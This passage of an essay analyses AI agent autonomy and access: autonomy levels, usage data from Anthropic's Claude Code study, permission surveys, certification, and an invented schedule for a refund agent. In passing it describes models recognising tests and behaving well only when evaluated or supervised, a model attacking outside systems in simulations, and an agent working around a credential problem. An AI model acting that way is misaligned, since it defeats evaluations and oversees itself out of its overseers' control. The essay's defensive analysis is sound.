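Mitchell and colleagues begin by ranking agents by how much control the model has over the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, its output determines which path the program takes, then which tools it uses, then whether it continues. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code. They then considered how the risks and benefits for 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and safety, change as autonomy increases. Some benefits, such as convenience, grow with autonomy,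 but so do most of the risks. They found no clear benefit that requires full autonomy, and concluded that agents under partial human control offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

They also cite a false alarm from 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is good evidence for an independent check, but weaker evidence that the check must always be a person, since people needed a second system to make the comparison.

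Supporters of full autonomy reply that highly capable AI could make up for human error and help with problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over such systems. The disagreement is about whether human control improves the result. It often does, but in Anthropic's study the testers had the final say and approved most of the dangerous commands.

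The definition is hard to apply to coding agents. A coding agent writes and runs code, which puts it at the top of the scale, but if it can't leave its sandbox, it stays within constraints and isn't fully autonomous under the definition. For such an agent, the rule means that people must set limits the agent can't change. Mitchell and colleagues don't list which decisions people should keep making, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give some examples, including system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records.

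Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct similarly ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It requires Microsoft's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around a rule. A model that reliably met these requirements might have stopped when it met the credential problem at PocketOS. But the code governs a model's behavior, not its access, so the token in PocketOS's files would have been just as dangerous if the model ignored the code. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans a revised version for 2027.

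Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compares advanced models to powerful insiders who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. The Next Web reported in October that he wants an authorised person always to be able to stop a model mid-task. The comparison is useful because companies already limit what trusted employees can do, and an agent, like an employee, acts with valid credentials. But being able to stop a model helps only if someone notices the problem. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an average time for detection and response of 15 hours, based on a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix.

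### Autonomy and access are separate choices

People often describe an agent as having "more autonomy" when they mean that it can do more things. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user's involvement. They set out five levels, named after the user's role, and illustrate them with an agent that researches the economic effects of AI:

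| Level | User's role | What happens in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a page on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent reads reports while the user analyses data, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and leads the work but asks the user which topics to explore |
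| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it needs something, such as a password or consent to an important action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only watch its activity or switch it off |

The agent has the same model and tools at every level, so its designers can choose how much it does alone without changing what it can do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating companies' own agents, adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

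*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adds a second scale for access. It starts with a model that works only with text it receives, then moves through harmless local tools, read-only access and changes that are easy to undo, and ends with final actions such as payments. One example is an agent that watches for new legislation all day and posts summaries to an internal dashboard. It works without supervision, at level 5, but can't alter any official record. In the opposite case, an agent can send formal notices or update a government database, but only when an official triggers each step.

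The legislation agent shows that a company can remove human approval without adding dangerous access, although an agent that only reads can still mislead people with a bad summary. Safin and Balta argue that decisions about approval and access affect each other, because an agent working alone has nobody to correct its mistakes. An agent that works more independently should be able to take fewer actions that are hard to undo.

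Requiring a person's approval may make less difference than the levels suggest. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a person to click "approve". If people give that approval easily, the risks are similar.

### How access widens in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows what programmers do when nobody sets a schedule for them. Among users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the next pause.)

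Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but have moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. It therefore advises governments to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, and not to require approval of every action.

That reading is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow or doing too much (17%). An interruption also comes too late to stop an action that takes seconds. The study covered people who had joined within the previous five months, so only heavy users could have reached 750 sessions, and they may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

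Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents outside Claude Code. A person was involved in some way in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex, where mistakes are harder to spot. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see what its customers' own systems did before or after a call.

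*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom let AI make decisions or take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49% could see and audit everything an agent did, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

Illumio, which sells ways to restrict access within networks, ran the survey and benefits if access seems too broad, but the results are still informative about what companies permit. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 69% of respondents thought limiting an AI's access mattered more than predicting every threat, yet only 25% named a defined list of permitted actions among their two main controls. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that companies plan to restrict an agent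 once they understand it better, but rarely reach that point.

In a separate survey of 202 large organisations, only 33% gave their agents least-privilege access (Lagonsin, 2026, *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence*).

Companies sometimes reduce the access they give agents. In July, 75% of organisations surveyed by VentureBeat let agents make some production changes after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. By August, the figure was 56% (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*). The July security incidents may have contributed to the drop, but it could also be because different people answered each survey.

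### When the model, the tools or the setting changes

A rule that widens access in steps depends on past behaviour predicting future behaviour. Nadella's comparison of agents with insiders is misleading here, because a promoted employee is still the same person, whereas an agent that moves to a new model may behave quite differently while holding the same credentials.

In simulations, newer Claude models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, but GPT-6 Astra attacked outside systems more often than earlier OpenAI models, so a company can't assume that an upgrade is at least as safe as the version it replaces. Users seem to assume it is. Anthropic found that the longest periods of unsupervised work in Claude Code grew steadily across model releases, with no sign that users started cautiously again with each new model.

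Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. An outside body would issue each certificate for a particular model, set of tools and environment, and a change to any of them would invalidate it. Renewal could be quicker after a minor change. The rule is sound, but suppliers release models every few months, so a slow certifier might approve a version that is about to be replaced.

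A company can speed up its own checks of a new model by giving it recorded requests that the old model handled, without letting it act on them. A thousand cases might take a day instead of months. The method is less reliable for long conversations, because the customer's recorded replies no longer fit once the new model asks a different question.

A new tool needs separate evidence, because it adds actions that the agent has never had the chance to misuse. It may also let the agent do more than the tool's name suggests. Parisel points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve somebody else's access to it. The possible effects of such an agent include whatever others could do with the access it can grant. In Illumio's survey, 26% of respondents were comfortable with AI granting or revoking permissions unsupervised.

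A good record with honest users is also weak evidence that an agent will withstand attackers. In the agencies' example of the support agent, the attacker got in through a third-party scheduling component that nobody had reviewed properly. The agent could have handled thousands of tickets perfectly before the attack, because the fault was in how the company had connected it.

### When a model recognises a test

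The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose a company runs 3,000 tests without a harmful action. The 3/n bound puts the rate of harmful actions below 0.1%. But if the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 are informative about real work, and the bound rises to

3 ÷ 300 = 1%.

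The company doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, so it can't make this correction precisely. The agencies recommend varying the timing and conditions of evaluations, which makes them harder to recognise. Real work under tight limits provides better evidence, because there is no simulation to detect.

Even then, an agent might behave well only while a person approves each action. A company can reduce this risk by making supervised and unsupervised work look the same to the agent. The agent sends the same request and gets the same confirmation whether a person or software approves the action. It could still tell the difference from how long approval takes.

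### When a better model makes an old permission riskier

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic accepts that the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's estimate is also for tasks that the model completes half the time, and it measures skill rather than how safely the model uses a credential.

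Greater skill can make an agent's existing access more dangerous, because an agent that can find unknown flaws can do more harm with the same permissions. AISI acknowledged that it had kept allowing internet access in its tests based on a judgement made for weaker models.

Upgrading an agent's model matters more for some permissions than for others. If a payment service refuses any refund above €50, a more capable agent still can't send a larger one through it. An open internet connection or the ability to run any command has no such limit, because what the agent can do with it depends on its skill. A company that upgrades its model should therefore reconsider these open-ended permissions first, and sometimes reduce them. The better model may make fewer mistakes and resist more attacks, but that has to be shown for the work in question.

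### An illustrative schedule for a refund agent

The following schedule is an invented example for an online shop whose refunds average €25. At every stage, the payment service allows only one refund per order, to the original payment method and for no more than the customer paid.

| Stage | Actions allowed | Spending limit | Evidence needed to advance | Events that move it back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
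| Testing | Read copies of old orders and issue refunds in a test system | No real money | No wrong refund in 1,000 past cases, and none in 300 attempts at fraud or prompt injection | An attempt to reach anything outside the test stops all work |
| Internal use | Read one customer's order and draft a refund for an employee to send | Nothing without an employee | No serious error in 1,000 drafts, and employees catch at least 95 of 100 deliberately wrong ones | A draft that reveals another customer's data returns it to testing |
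| Limited pilot | Issue refunds alone to 5% of customers | €50 each, €500 a day | No wrong refund in 1,000, or one in 1,600, and a successful rehearsal of stopping the agent | A successful manipulation, or a second wrong refund, returns it to drafting |
| General use | Issue refunds alone to all customers | €100 each, €5,000 a day | A higher limit needs a new pilot | A successful manipulation, or a day of unusually high refunds, returns it to drafting |

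The deliberately wrong drafts test the employees. If they approve everything, 1,000 approved drafts are no evidence that the agent is reliable.

At €25 each, the pilot's daily limit allows 20 refunds, so 1,000 refunds take at least 50 days. A clean record then supports an error rate below about 0.3%, and so does one mistake in 1,600. In general use the agent could issue 200 refunds a day. An error rate of 0.3% would mean 0.6 wrong refunds a day, costing at most

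0.6 × €100 = €60.

Requiring 3,000 clean refunds would lower that figure to €20 a day but extend the pilot to 150 days. The extra evidence probably isn't worth the wait for this shop, but it would be for an agent that could make payments of €100,000.

The daily limit protects against attacks, which the error rate doesn't predict. If the shop takes 15 hours to notice and respond, as in Trellix's survey, an attack could run past midnight and use two days' allowance. The shop would then lose at most €1,000 in refunds during the pilot and €10,000 in general use. An attack could also leak customer data, so to limit this the agent's credential should give access only to the order under discussion.

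When an agent gets a new model, it goes back to drafting until it passes the earlier tests again. A new tool starts in testing, while the agent keeps its existing refund permissions as long as the new tool can't be combined with them to cause harm. Software should withdraw access automatically when one of the listed events occurs, but only a named person should be able to restore it. Nandakumara likewise thinks an agent without a named owner shouldn't be in production.

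Automatic withdrawal means that a false alarm delays refunds, and someone could set one off on purpose by sending the agent an obvious attack. The shop needs enough employees to handle refunds by hand while it investigates, or its managers will be tempted to turn automatic withdrawal off.
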